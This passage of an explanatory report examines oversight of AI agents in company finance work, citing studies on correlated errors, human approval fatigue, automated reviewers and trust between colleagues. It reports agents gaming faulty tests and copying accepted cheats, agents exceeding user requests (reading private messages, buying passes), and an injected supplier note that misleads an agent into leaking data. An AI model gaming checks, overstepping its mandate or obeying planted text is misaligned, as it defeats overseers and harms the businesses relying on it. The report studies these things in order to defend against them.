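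These studies used test questions, so r for invoice agents could be higher or lower. It probably depends on the kind of error. Two copies of a model may well both follow an instruction planted in an email, while mistakes in a long task may be closer to random.

An approving agent can also be too lenient. In Project Vend, Anthropic had an agent called Claudius run a small shop, and it gave out too many discounts and free items. Anthropic then added a supervising agent, Seymour Cash, which told Claudius that "All financial decisions require CEO approval". Discounts fell by about 80%, the number of free items halved, and Seymour Cash refused over a hundred requests for leniency towards customers.

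The supervisor appeared to reduce discounts, but it also approved about eight requests for refunds or credit for every one it refused. A company that counted names in the approval log would have found two parties behind each of those refunds. The Decoder called the results mixed. Anthropic made other improvements to the shop in the same phase, which may explain part of the drop in discounts.

### How cheating spread between agents

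Agents can also pick up each other's failings while they work. Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents for *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*. Reward hacking means getting a passing mark by exploiting flaws in how the work is graded. Vaid gave the agents programming problems in which one test was faulty, so correct code would fail it. He told them not to tailor their code to the tests, and to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. An agent cheated if it tailored its code to pass the faulty test.

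In the first experiment, 7% of agents working alone cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of everyone's submissions. Of the agents that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

Another experiment added an AI reviewer that ran on the same model as the workers, and it approved only 1 of 172 cheats. A reviewer can therefore catch faults in work done by the same model, at least when the fault is visible in the work and the reviewer is looking for it. But rejecting the cheats didn't reliably prevent more cheating. They stayed in the record, nearly all marked as rejected, and 59 of the 172 workers that saw them went on to cheat.

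Corrections worked better early. When the record didn't show whether a cheat had been accepted, a warning from an honest agent in the team chat held cheating to 20%. Once the record showed that the cheat had been accepted, 82% cheated despite the same warning. A note that an audit had reversed the acceptance cut copying from 96% to 68%.

The habit also carried over to new problems. Vaid gave some agents a second problem in the same conversation, this time with nothing in the shared record. Of those that had seen an accepted cheat during the first problem, 70% cheated on the second, compared with 32% of those whose record had been empty from the start. The rate was 39% when a fresh agent took over with only the notes of an agent that had seen a cheat, which suggests that starting a new agent for each batch of work may help.

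All the tasks were programming problems with a faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments. Most experiments used a single OpenAI model. Claude Opus 5.5, the one Anthropic model tested, never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Vaid mentions another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats more often than an OpenAI model, so which model cheats more may depend on the setting.

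A payment team could easily have the same set-up, though the percentages can't predict how its invoice agents would behave. The agents might share a log of past approvals. If one agent skips the comparison with the supplier file and the payment goes through, the others can see that the system accepted the shortcut. Vaid suggests marking work as accepted only after it passes tests that the agents can't see. A company could also hide rejected entries from other agents, though Vaid leaves to future research whether removing a rejected cheat stops the cheating from spreading.

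### Permissions that add up

Several agents may complete a transaction that none of them could complete alone. Suppose one agent reads suppliers' mail and submits requests, a second updates the supplier file on request, and a third approves invoices under €500 if the account number matches the file. None of them has permission to approve payments to an account it chooses. But if the first agent accepts a forged letter giving a new account number, the second changes the file and the third approves an invoice that now matches it.

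Separation of duties has never done much to stop employees who conspire, but proposing a fraud to a colleague is risky, and that deters many people from trying. Agents with separate duties can break the same rules without conspiring, because each only has to carry out a request that looks normal.

*Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026), which sets out a method for specifying and controlling company agents, requires software to check permissions again at every handover. If the software denies an action, the agent may not try again through another tool or agent. This would stop an invoice agent from asking another agent with wider access to make a change that the software had denied. It wouldn't stop the payment in the example, because every agent had permission for its own step, so the software had no reason to deny any of them.

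As with Bob's move to finance, the system would need a history of the invoice to catch that payment. The history would have to record what caused each step as well as which account performed it. It would then show that one letter had led to both the new entry in the supplier file and the invoice that the third agent compared with that entry.

### Restoring the second party

One fairly easy remedy is to apply the rule to people instead of accounts. If the clerk's agent enters an invoice, no other agent acting for the clerk should be able to approve it. The system can enforce this only if it can identify the person each agent is acting for, which it can't do when agents run under borrowed accounts. Koumpan and Dimpi (2026), in *Governing Agentic AI in Enterprise Operations*, propose recording every handover as a branch of the original human authorisation, so that anyone can trace a sub-agent's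 action back to a particular person's decision.

The company should also consider who can change an agent. It can add to each person's permissions those of every agent that person can direct or reconfigure, and then count again. If the analyst edits the instructions of both the agent that enters invoices and an agent that approves them, he effectively holds two permissions that the company wouldn't allow any employee to combine. *ContextNest* (2026) bars people, however senior, from approving their own versions of the documents that agents read. The server enforces this rule, so a faulty program on someone's computer can't bypass it. If the company applied the same rule to agents' instructions, the analyst would need a colleague to approve each edit.

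The model supplier can change every agent that uses its model, so applied strictly, the rule would count all those agents as one party. Few companies could avoid this, so most will have to accept some shared dependence and note it on the trust map. The rule also doesn't prevent shared errors, since two people's agents can run on the same model and make the same mistake.

Using a different model as the checker addresses shared errors, but the models that differ most from the leading ones are often much weaker. When two checkers have different error rates, p₁ and p₂, the formula becomes

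P(both miss) = p₁p₂ + r√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

The leading models that Hossain and colleagues tested were wrong about 8% of the time. The small open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were wrong about 34% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of only 0.07 with those of the leading models. Using these averages, a leading model and a small one would both be wrong in about 3.6% of cases, while two leading models whose errors had a correlation of 0.56 would both be wrong in about 4.8%. The weaker checker therefore lets slightly fewer errors through, but it would also object wrongly in about 30% of all cases, against about 3% for the stronger one. Someone has to deal with those objections, and people may stop taking them seriously. A company would do better to measure the correlation on its own invoices, using a few hundred with known errors, than to assume that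 a different brand of model makes independent errors.

A fixed rule in ordinary software, such as the comparison with the supplier file, is often the better checker where one exists. It never reads the supplier's letter, so the letter can't mislead it, and its misses should correlate little with the agent's misreadings. If so, and if each misses 5%, both would miss close to the 0.25% that the finance director hoped for. The check depends on the agent having no way to change the file, even through another agent. The rule has nothing to compare a new supplier against, and it can't tell whether a delivery arrived. Someone also has to write the rules, keep them up to date and resist pressure to loosen them when they cause delays.

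For these cases the company still needs a second person, as Amazon decided for production access. This remedy takes the most staff time. If checking an invoice properly takes three minutes, checking 2,000 invoices a month takes 100 hours. If 20 suppliers a month change their bank details and confirming each change by phone takes 15 minutes, the calls take five hours. A company can therefore check every change of bank details thoroughly even if it doesn't have enough staff time to do the same for every invoice.

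A second person's check is also only as independent as the tools he uses. In a survey by SonarSource, which sells code-checking software, 96% of developers didn't trust AI-written code to work correctly, but only 48% always checked it before submitting it. TechTarget also quotes Andrew Cornwall, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, who expects that the volume of AI-written code may overwhelm human testers, who will then turn to AI for help. If the manager checks the invoice agent's work with an assistant built on the same model, the log will contain a second person's approval, but his decision may rest on the same misreading. The company could require him to compare the account number with the supplier file himself before he approves a change of bank details.

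## When human approval is a real check

An *approval gate* is a point where an agent must stop until a person, or another system, allows the next action. A person can allow it without checking the request. A manager who has to compare account numbers before he approves a change of bank details will probably do it carefully in the first week. But if the agent gets every number right for three months, he has less and less reason to check, and the log can't show whether he still does.

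### Why checking weakens as agents improve

In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) argued that automating an industrial process may expand the problems with its human operators instead of removing them. Designers automate what they can and leave the operator to watch the machine and take over when it fails. Watching doesn't maintain the skills needed to take over, so a once experienced operator may become an inexperienced one. Takeovers also tend to happen when something has gone wrong, which calls for more skill than usual. Bainbridge noted that making operators keep a log doesn't guarantee attention, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are, and clicking "approve" takes even less thought.

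In the supplier payment example, the clerk used to enter hundreds of invoices a month and knew what a normal one from each supplier looked like. Now she sees only the ones the agent sets aside. As the agent improves, she and the manager see fewer errors and get less practice at spotting them.

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. It can lead to errors of commission and errors of omission, which *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* explains for clinical work. The manager commits an error of commission if he approves a payment even though the invoice in front of him shows a different sum. He commits an error of omission if he pays a duplicate invoice because the agent didn't flag it.

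Experience only partly protects people from being misled by wrong AI suggestions. In an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, which the review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes, 27 radiologists rated mammograms using suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists, and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The review warns against applying these figures directly to practice, partly because the AI product was simulated.

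### How people supervise agents at work

When prompts are frequent, reviewers face fatigue as well as automation bias. Much of the public data on this comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which for a long time asked users for approval by default before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of these requests, and its later *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a figure of 97%. Users rejected 39% of the plans the agent proposed.

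The 97% approval rate is weak evidence by itself for Anthropic's view that many people click without reading. If one request in 500 is harmful, a perfect reviewer still approves 99.8% of requests. People might also reject more plans than single commands, even if they read both equally carefully, because a plan gives them more to disagree with.

An experiment in the same article is more informative. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, a permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command, which would not run even if approved. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's automated reviewer, a model that checks actions before they run, blocked 89% of the same commands.

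Anthropic was testing a feature of its own product. The testers weren't working on their own code, so they had little to lose, and people guarding their employer's bank account would probably do better. Testers who clicked fastest may also have reached the most prompts, which could explain part of the drop over a session. Even so, 13.6% is low enough that a company shouldn't assume its own reviewers are good without testing them.

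Many users avoid approval prompts. By June 2026, about half of those who used Claude Code from the command line had written a rule that let some commands run without asking, often one broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. If a company requires approval of every step, its staff may therefore be approving far fewer steps than the policy suggests.

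Experienced users also supervise differently. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while those with about 750 did so in over 40%. Experienced users interrupted more often too, in about 9% of turns (stretches of work by the agent), compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving steps to watching and stepping in. It argues that people need to be able to intervene when it matters, and that requiring approval of every action would cause friction without necessarily making anyone safer.

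This reading is plausible but somewhat generous. Even experienced users leave more than 90% of turns alone, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. Many interruptions have little to do with safety. In about 32% of them, users supplied missing technical context or corrections, and in 17% they stepped in because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Anthropic acknowledges that software is unusually easy to supervise because people can test it before release. A finance department, by contrast, often learns that it paid the wrong account only when the real supplier complains.

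Agents that companies build for themselves seem to get less freedom. In *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 teams and surveyed people who build agents, 86 of whom had a system in use or in a pilot. Of the 60 who answered a question about autonomy, 68% said their agent took at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 47% said fewer than five. In 16 of the 20 interviews, the agent followed a sequence of tasks that people had fixed in advance. The survey drew disproportionately on the researchers' professional networks and ended in October 2025, so typical agents may run for longer now. The step counts also don't measure how closely the person checked the agent's work.

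### Experiments on reviewing agents' work

Reviewers do better when they can see what led up to a request. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives an example similar to the supplier payment. A user asks an agent to reconcile invoices and send the auditor only the summary totals. Text in a supplier's note misleads the agent into copying raw invoice rows into a file and asking to send it to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name looks ordinary, so the request alone gives the reviewer no reason to refuse.

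Eighty volunteers each judged 12 such requests, half of them unsafe, in one of four displays:

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Also the user's instructions and a full log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
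| The same facts, with the consequence stated and linked to the evidence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. Organising those facts may have helped further, but the statistical range includes the possibility of no effect. The facts came from a monitor that records what the agent does and never reads the agent's own account. A manager who approves from an agent-written summary has no such independent record.

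A clearer display can also make people too confident. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, ran three studies of 12 people each with an agent that browses the web. Their redesigned display of the agent's work helped people find errors faster but had no meaningful effect on overall accuracy. When participants missed an error, they were more confident than before that the agent was right. Those who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process had seemed reasonable. The researchers conclude that the usual lists and summaries of an agent's steps create an "illusion of accountability".

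Confidence was an equally poor guide in programming work. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 36 people used an agent whose code sometimes had a fault that the supplied checks didn't reveal. They fixed the fault in 28 of 71 tasks. In 79% of the tasks where they missed it, they still rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the fault and 5.8 minutes where they didn't. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the faults and beginners 17%. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

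Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden faults that came straight after a task in which the agent had visibly failed. When one correct task came in between, they fixed 1 of 11. These samples are small, but they suggest that the alertness people gain from a failure may wear off quickly.

### Three hundred requests a day

Suppose the company's agents ask for approval 300 times a day and 0.2% of the requests are harmful. That makes 0.6 harmful requests a day, or three in a working week. The number that a reviewer stops each day is

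stopped = N × h × s × c

where N is the number of requests, h the share that are harmful, s the share of harmful requests that reach the reviewer, and c the share of those that the reviewer catches. With invented but reasonable values:

| Arrangement | Requests seen | s | c | Stopped per day | Let through in 250 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A tired reviewer sees everything | 300 | 100% | 20% | 0.12 | 120 |
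| An attentive reviewer sees the riskiest tenth | 30 | 90% | 80% | 0.43 | 42 |
| An attentive reviewer sees a random tenth | 30 | 10% | 80% | 0.05 | 138 |

The attentive reviewer stops more than three times as much harm while looking at a tenth of the requests. The 80% catch rate is optimistic. In the experiment with 80 volunteers, people refused only 76% of unsafe requests even with the best display. Half the requests they saw were unsafe, and harm is probably harder to spot when it is rare. But if the attentive reviewer catches only 40%, roughly the rate at which Dissanayake's participants fixed hidden faults, he still stops 0.22 harmful requests a day, nearly twice as many as the tired reviewer.

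How the company sorts requests matters more than the exact catch rate. If the attentive reviewer catches 80%, the requests he sees must contain at least a quarter of the harm for this arrangement to beat the tired reviewer. A random tenth of requests would contain only about a tenth of the harm, so the company needs some way to recognise risky requests, such as those involving a new account number, a large sum or a supplier it has never paid before.

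Reviewing fewer requests can also take less time, even when each gets a longer review. At 33 seconds each, 300 requests take two and three quarter hours, which few managers have, while 30 requests at three minutes each take an hour and a half.

Sorting requests doesn't by itself make people better at judging them, though. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) cites a comparison of ways to oversee agents that operate a computer. In that comparison, the method had more effect on how many problematic actions people encountered than on their ability to correct them.

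### Comparing oversight practices

Companies can choose from several practices, most of which they can combine:

| Practice | What it needs | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of every step | Few steps and an unhurried reviewer | Long sessions, in which people click through or turn the prompts off |
| Gates for irreversible actions | A reliable way to tell what can't be undone | Harm that builds up over harmless-looking steps |
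| Random sampling | Someone who checks the sampled work thoroughly | Rare harm, and harm that someone has to stop beforehand |
| Seeded test errors | Realistic errors that can't take effect | Kinds of error that nobody thought of |
| Automated reviewers that escalate | Evidence other than the agent's own account | Errors that the reviewer shares with the agent |
| Spending and scope limits | Enforcement outside the agent | Small losses that stay within the limits |
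| Autonomy widened in stages | Thorough checks in the early stages | New kinds of task and new versions of the model |

Approving every step can work for short tasks. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a lounge pass or reading private messages. People who had to approve every action blocked 60% of these. But they spent less than two and a half minutes on approvals in total, and few people will stay that attentive all day. A practitioner interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) said that following an agent's reasoning too closely makes a user "more of a maintainer of AI".

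*Requiring approval for irreversible actions* need not produce many prompts. Anthropic estimates that only 0.8% of the actions agents take through its public interface are irreversible. *Magentic-UI* (2025) describes a web agent that must get approval before it submits a form, sends an email or buys something, but not before an ordinary search. A language model decides which actions need approval and is instructed to ask when unsure. If it wrongly considers an action harmless, no one is asked to approve it. The Australian Government expects its agencies to provide for human intervention in irreversible or high-risk actions.

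A company can also reduce the number of irreversible actions. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends having agents prefer drafts, dry runs and staged execution. The invoice agent's payments could wait in a queue until the afternoon, which would give people a few hours to cancel one. A gate can still miss the harmful step. It would stop the agent before it sent the auditor's file, but by then the agent had already done the harm by copying the raw rows.

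*Random sampling* finds common errors but usually misses rare ones. Some of the teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed have a model rate its confidence in each of the agent's answers. Experts check the low-rated answers and a random sample of the high-rated ones. In the example above, the attentive reviewer never sees 270 of the day's requests, which contain an average of 0.06 harmful ones. If he also checks ten of the 270 at random each day, he will see a harmful one about once in 450 working days. But if the agent misreads the date on 2% of invoices, the same sample will include one of these errors about once a week.

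*Seeded test errors* measure what share of harmful requests reviewers catch. A company can't calculate this from its logs, because they don't show which harmful requests its reviewers missed. Anthropic's experiment with the testers is a good model, because it changed only what the prompt displayed and nothing dangerous could run. Airports use a similar method when software adds images of fake weapons to X-ray scans of luggage. If a company plants two errors each working day and a reviewer catches 32 of the 40 in a month, the reviewer's true catch rate is probably between 65% and 90%.

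Seeding errors may also improve the reviewers' performance. In Dissanayake and colleagues' study, participants fixed 28% of hidden faults in the first round and 51% in the second, after seeing how their earlier solutions had performed. Practice may explain part of this, and a laboratory study can't show how a finance department would respond over a year. It is fairer to tell staff in advance that some requests are tests. If the test errors are too easy to spot, the reviewers will look better than they are.

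*Automated reviewers* don't get tired. Anthropic's reviewer is given the user's request and the action the agent is trying to take, but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't use them to get an action approved. A fast filter flags anything suspicious, and a slower second check clears most of the false alarms. The agent has to stop and ask a person after three blocks in a row or 20 in one session. An early version wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions and missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond its instructions.

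In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the automated reviewer recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. This suggests using software to find dangerous requests and asking a person whether she wants them carried out. Anthropic says the automated reviewer can't replace careful human review of high-stakes systems. If the reviewer runs on a model similar to the agent's, the two may also share blind spots, as two checking agents do.

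Escalation helps only if the person makes a good decision. In another of Yan's groups, a model referred all seven excessive actions to the participants, who approved 46% of them anyway. Some participants may not have minded. Most let the agent phone the airport to confirm a flight, for example. But 41% let it read their bank transactions, which nobody had asked it to do.

A supplier can replace human approval with automated review by changing a default setting. Anthropic made automated review the default for individual and team subscribers in August 2026 and has said it plans to do the same for large companies after notifying their administrators. If a company's trust map shows a developer approving each command, someone should check that this is still true. Administrators can lock the setting for everyone.

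*Spending and scope limits* work even when nobody is paying attention. If an agent can pay at most €500 per invoice and €5,000 a day, it can't lose more than €5,000 in a day, whatever it misunderstands. Many teams in *Measuring Agents in Production* relied on such constraints. One agent could write reports about faults in a live system but couldn't change the system. Markovic (2026) reports in *AI tests the limits of enterprise security governance* that Amazon Web Services advises setting security limits outside the agent, because agents can misinterpret or work around rules in their instructions.

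People are often reluctant to set firm limits. Yan asked a third group to write standing rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. Given the options "allow", "ask" and "never", they chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. When the agent asked about an excessive action, they approved it 67% of the time. As a result, this group's blocking rate was about 20 percentage points lower than that of people asked to approve every action. Yan added participants to this group after random assignment had ended, which makes the comparison a little less reliable. It still seems wise for the company to set the important limits itself instead of leaving them to each user.

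*Widening autonomy in stages* means starting with human approval and relaxing it as the agent proves reliable. Amazon Web Services advises organisations to "treat it like probation for a new hire" and keep the option to narrow the agent's freedom again. A statistical rule of thumb gives a rough idea of how long probation should last: if an agent completes n tasks without an error, we can be 95% confident that its error rate is below 3/n. Showing that fewer than 0.2% of its requests are harmful therefore takes 1,500 harmless requests, or five days' work in the example.

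That holds only if the reviewer would have noticed the harm. If 0.2% of the requests are harmful, a tired reviewer who catches a fifth of them has a more than 50% chance of finding nothing wrong in 1,500 requests. The company would then give the agent more freedom because the reviewer had missed the harmful requests. A new model version should start probation again, at least for the tasks that could do the most damage.

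### Whether oversight rules can make matters worse

The policy researcher Ben Green argues that rules requiring human oversight can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 such policies and found two main problems. People are mostly unable to do what the policies expect of them. The policies therefore give a false sense of security and legitimise faulty or controversial systems, because an agency can answer critics by saying a person makes the final decision. When something goes wrong, the vendor and the agency can shift the blame to that person.

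A company might buy an agent that isn't accurate enough to make payments alone and rely on a manager's approval to catch its mistakes. If the manager gets 300 requests a day, he has little time to check each one. When a false payment goes out, the log names him as the approver, although the people who chose the agent and set his workload had far more influence over the outcome.

One reply is that a company can test oversight like any other control, just as an auditor tries a door's handle instead of relying on the policy that it be locked. A company could insert deliberate errors for reviewers to find, set a minimum catch rate, and reduce the agent's authority whenever reviewers fall below that rate. Green's own proposal goes in this direction. Before adopting an algorithm, agencies would have to show that it is appropriate for the decision and that evidence supports the planned form of oversight,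 then submit both justifications to public review.

This reply seems largely right for payments, where everyone can agree that an account number is wrong. It is weaker for decisions such as hiring, where people disagree about what counts as an error, so nobody can seed one without taking a side. The company also has a reason to make its own tests easy, so someone outside the team that runs the agent should design them. Even a high catch rate doesn't show whether the organisation should be using the system for this purpose at all, which is Green's first question.

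The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of AI systems it classes as high-risk. *Beyond Automation*, an article on AI in medicine, sets out the main requirements. Under Article 14, developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively, in proportion to the risk, the system's autonomy and the context. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, stay alert to automation bias, and interpret the system's output. Where appropriate, they must also be able to disregard, override or reverse that output, or interrupt the system. Article 26 requires organisations that use such a system to assign its oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

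These are sensible demands, but they don't include a test. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* points out that current legislation doesn't define the criteria for adequate supervision. A company might therefore train a reviewer, give him a stop button and document both, without finding out how many errors he catches.

The duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), an amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. An agent that ranks job applicants would be high-risk under the Act, but one that enters invoices probably would not.

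### What a meaningful check requires

*Beyond Automation* argues that clinicians can't meaningfully supervise a system if they lack the knowledge, authority, time, information or independence to challenge its output. Much the same applies to a manager who approves an agent's work.

An approver needs enough time to check every request properly. If that would take more hours than the approver has, the company should send fewer requests or find a second reviewer, because telling the approver to be careful won't give them more time.

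He needs *information* that doesn't come from the agent, such as the supplier's original letter and the account number on file. He also needs to see the earlier steps that matter, such as where an attachment's contents came from.

*Competence* means knowing the work well enough to recognise a bad result. Bainbridge's argument implies that reviewers lose it unless they keep doing some of the work themselves. The clerk could enter a few dozen invoices by hand each month, chosen at random so that she sees ordinary ones as well as the agent's problem cases. This uses up some of the time the agent saves, but it gives the company someone who can take over if the agent fails.

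The software, as well as the policy, has to let the approver refuse. A manager who can only add a comment while a payment goes ahead isn't a check on it. The compliance guide *The EU AI Act*, written for healthcare facilities, says that overseers need both the authority and the technical means to adapt or switch off a system.

Finally, there should be *no penalty for refusing*. This condition is probably the easiest to overlook, because few companies punish refusals on purpose. But if the manager's bonus depends on paying invoices on time, or if every invoice he refuses comes back to him as manual work, refusing has an immediate downside for him that approving usually doesn't. The company can give him time for the extra work and leave refused invoices out of his targets, even those that turn out to have been correct. It can also ask the last few people who refused a request what happened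 to them afterwards.

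## What agents do to trust between colleagues

Even a manager with the time and information to check an agent's work still relies on what his colleagues tell him. Suppose a clerk writes that she has phoned a supplier and confirmed its new bank details. He believes her partly because she has never been wrong about a supplier, and partly because her note is careful, giving the time of the call and the name of the person she spoke to. An agent could draft an equally careful note even if nobody had phoned.

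### What a careful note used to prove

The manager's habit of trusting careful notes made sense when careful notes took work. Bayes' rule shows how much he could learn from one:

odds after reading = odds before × P(careful | phoned) / P(careful | didn't phone)

In an invented example, clerks make the phone call 70% of the time. When people write their own notes, 80% of those who phoned write a careful one, but only 20% of those who didn't, because making up details takes effort and nerve. A careful note raises the chance that someone phoned from 70% to about 90%. Once agents draft the notes, careful notes might come from 95% of those who phoned and 90% of those who didn't. The same note then raises the chance only to about 71%, so the manager learns almost nothing from it, though he reads it as he did before.

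*The Fabricated Front* (Van Nuenen, Sachdeva and Chopra, 2026) lists five things that people normally infer from a colleague's work and that AI can hide: whose views it expresses, whether the colleague can explain and defend it, whether they were unsure, whether they were paying attention, and how much effort they made. The paper also analyses 1,250 interviews in which Anthropic's AI interviewer asked people about using AI at work.

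Workers protected some of these cues much more than others. For views and the ability to defend the work, Van Nuenen and colleagues counted 344 cases of people trying to keep the cue accurate and 464 of people letting AI obscure it. For uncertainty, attention and effort, the counts were 50 and 822. One explanation they offer is that readers can catch a strange tone or an invented quotation, but can't tell from a finished memo that hesitation or hours of work are missing. If so, the manager, who mostly wants to know whether the clerk was sure, can't find that out from the memo.

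A language model did most of the sorting, though two people who checked a sample largely agreed with the results. The interviewees came from crowdwork platforms and described their own conduct to a machine, so the counts cover only what people admit to and don't measure how their colleagues react.

The interviews are most useful for their individual stories. One worker let AI do all the work on a database design, and colleagues now come to that person "for domain knowledge". A trust map would show this as several new arrows pointing to someone who may not have the answers. Another worker edits AI-written reports before sending them and sometimes adds a grammatical mistake so that colleagues will think a human wrote them. Mistakes are therefore a poor sign of human effort.

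A person's reputation can also fall without them knowing. The owner of a small handyman business worked out that the firm's graphic designer was just using AI. The owner didn't confront her, but began writing instructions to her as if prompting the AI directly, and wondered about skipping "the middleman".

The natural remedy, asking the sender to explain the work, may not help. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026) warns that workers may not understand finished-looking work well enough to check, change or build on it. The risk is greater with agents, because their makers design them to let people take on unfamiliar tasks with less supervision.

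### Work that looks finished

AI-generated work that looks polished but leaves the recipient to do the thinking is commonly called *workslop*. The coaching company BetterUp and Stanford's Social Media Lab surveyed 1,150 full-time US desk workers about it in September 2025. According to BetterUp's *Workslop is the new busywork. And it's costing millions*, 40% had received some in the previous month, and each incident took about two hours to resolve.

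The researchers estimate that workslop costs $186 a month. Fortune (2025) describes this as a cost per employee, but the researchers' total of $9 million a year for a company of 10,000 implies that it applies only to the roughly 41% who receive workslop (4,100 people × $186 × 12 months). These figures are based on people's own estimates of their time and pay.

BetterUp reports that about half of recipients also saw the sender as less creative, capable and reliable, and 42% saw them as less trustworthy. A third told teammates about the incident. In terms of Mayer and colleagues' model, recipients judged the sender lower on both ability and integrity.

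These answers are weaker evidence than they look. The survey asked people to recall work that was bad by definition, so they would naturally think less of whoever sent it. It had no comparison group who received equally bad work written by a colleague without AI, and Axios' *AI "workslop" sabotages productivity, study finds* (2025) notes that people wrote poor memos before AI. BetterUp also sells training for the problem it measured. The survey does show that many workers believe they can recognise such work and hold it against the sender, which is enough to change whom they go to next time.

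Many people who receive poor AI-generated work also send it. In *Why People Create AI "Workslop"*, Niederhoffer, Robichaux and Hancock (2026) report that 53% of those surveyed admitted that at least some of the AI-generated work they sent to colleagues was unhelpful, low effort or low quality. For one in ten, at least half of it was. They blame management more than laziness. Leaders had encouraged 41% of respondents to use AI without giving them detailed instructions, according to those respondents, and many felt overstretched. People who felt competent and in control of the tools were half as likely to produce workslop.

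Niederhoffer and colleagues also write that trust within a team "reduced workslop by 61%". A survey taken at one time can't show that trust caused the reduction. Trust may lead people to ask for help instead of sending poor work, but teammates who keep sending each other poor work will also lose trust in each other.

The best evidence from inside a company comes from Microsoft. For *What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?*, Choudhuri, Meijer and colleagues (2026) interviewed 22 employees and then, in July and August 2026, collected 1,534 valid survey responses from 20,000 invitations. One optional question asked what counts as good or bad practice when a colleague uses AI on work that reaches the respondent. Of 991 usable answers, 187 (18.9%) described AI moving work onto the recipient, who then lost trust in the sender. The researchers did not ask the other respondents whether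 this had happened to them, so the true share could well be higher. The study relies on self-reports and covers only one company, which sells AI tools.

In the interviews, the clearest sign of a human colleague's competence was that people had stopped needing to check their work, but people wanted accuracy from AI and kept checking it. When a trusted colleague forwards an agent's work, the recipient has to choose whether to check it. If they can see only the sender's name, they will probably not check, because that is less tiring.

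An error that gets through this way can spread. The Next Web's *Harvard Business Review warns AI 'workslop' is rotting companies from the inside* describes mistakes compounding across departments until the organisation's shared knowledge deteriorates. This is a plausible warning rather than a measured effect, and it fits meeting notes particularly well. A project lead interviewed by Van Nuenen and colleagues said that people take less part in meetings, or skip them, because AI will write the notes. But the notes sometimes omit assigned tasks and turn passing remarks into tasks, and when fewer people attend, fewer can correct these errors.

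### The price of admitting it

The obvious remedy, having people say when they have used AI, reduces trust in those who are honest. In 2025, the management researchers Schilke and Reimann published 13 experiments in which people who disclosed using AI were consistently trusted less. The experiments had over 5,000 participants, according to the University of Arizona's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*. Trust fell whether disclosure was voluntary or compulsory. The effect was smaller but still present among participants who liked technology and considered AI accurate.

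Schilke and Reimann also found that people lose more trust when someone else exposes their use of AI than when they disclose it themselves. If exposure reduces trust twice as much as disclosure, a worker who cares only about reputation does better to keep quiet as long as the chance of getting caught is below one half, which it probably is for a short email.

A software developer told Anthropic's interviewer that the developers share AI tools openly with each other but "completely hide it from management". The developer finished one task in 16 minutes and kept the rest of the day for themselves. A company that asks only managers to fill in the trust map will miss arrangements like this.

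Experiments, unlike surveys, can show that disclosing AI use causes a loss of trust, but not how large that loss is between colleagues who have worked together for years. The researchers, writing for the University of Arizona, say it is also unclear whether the loss will fade as AI becomes more common.

The type of message seems to matter. *Standard-Anchored Delegation in Teachers' Use of Generative AI* (2026) summarises research in which recipients saw AI use as a sign of low effort and insincerity, while users of AI writing tools found them acceptable for formal messages but inauthentic for personal ones. A supplier reminder is therefore safer to delegate than a performance review. One employee quoted by Niederhoffer and colleagues "gave up all hope" of promotion after noticing that a review didn't sound like the manager and reused the employee's own self-evaluation.

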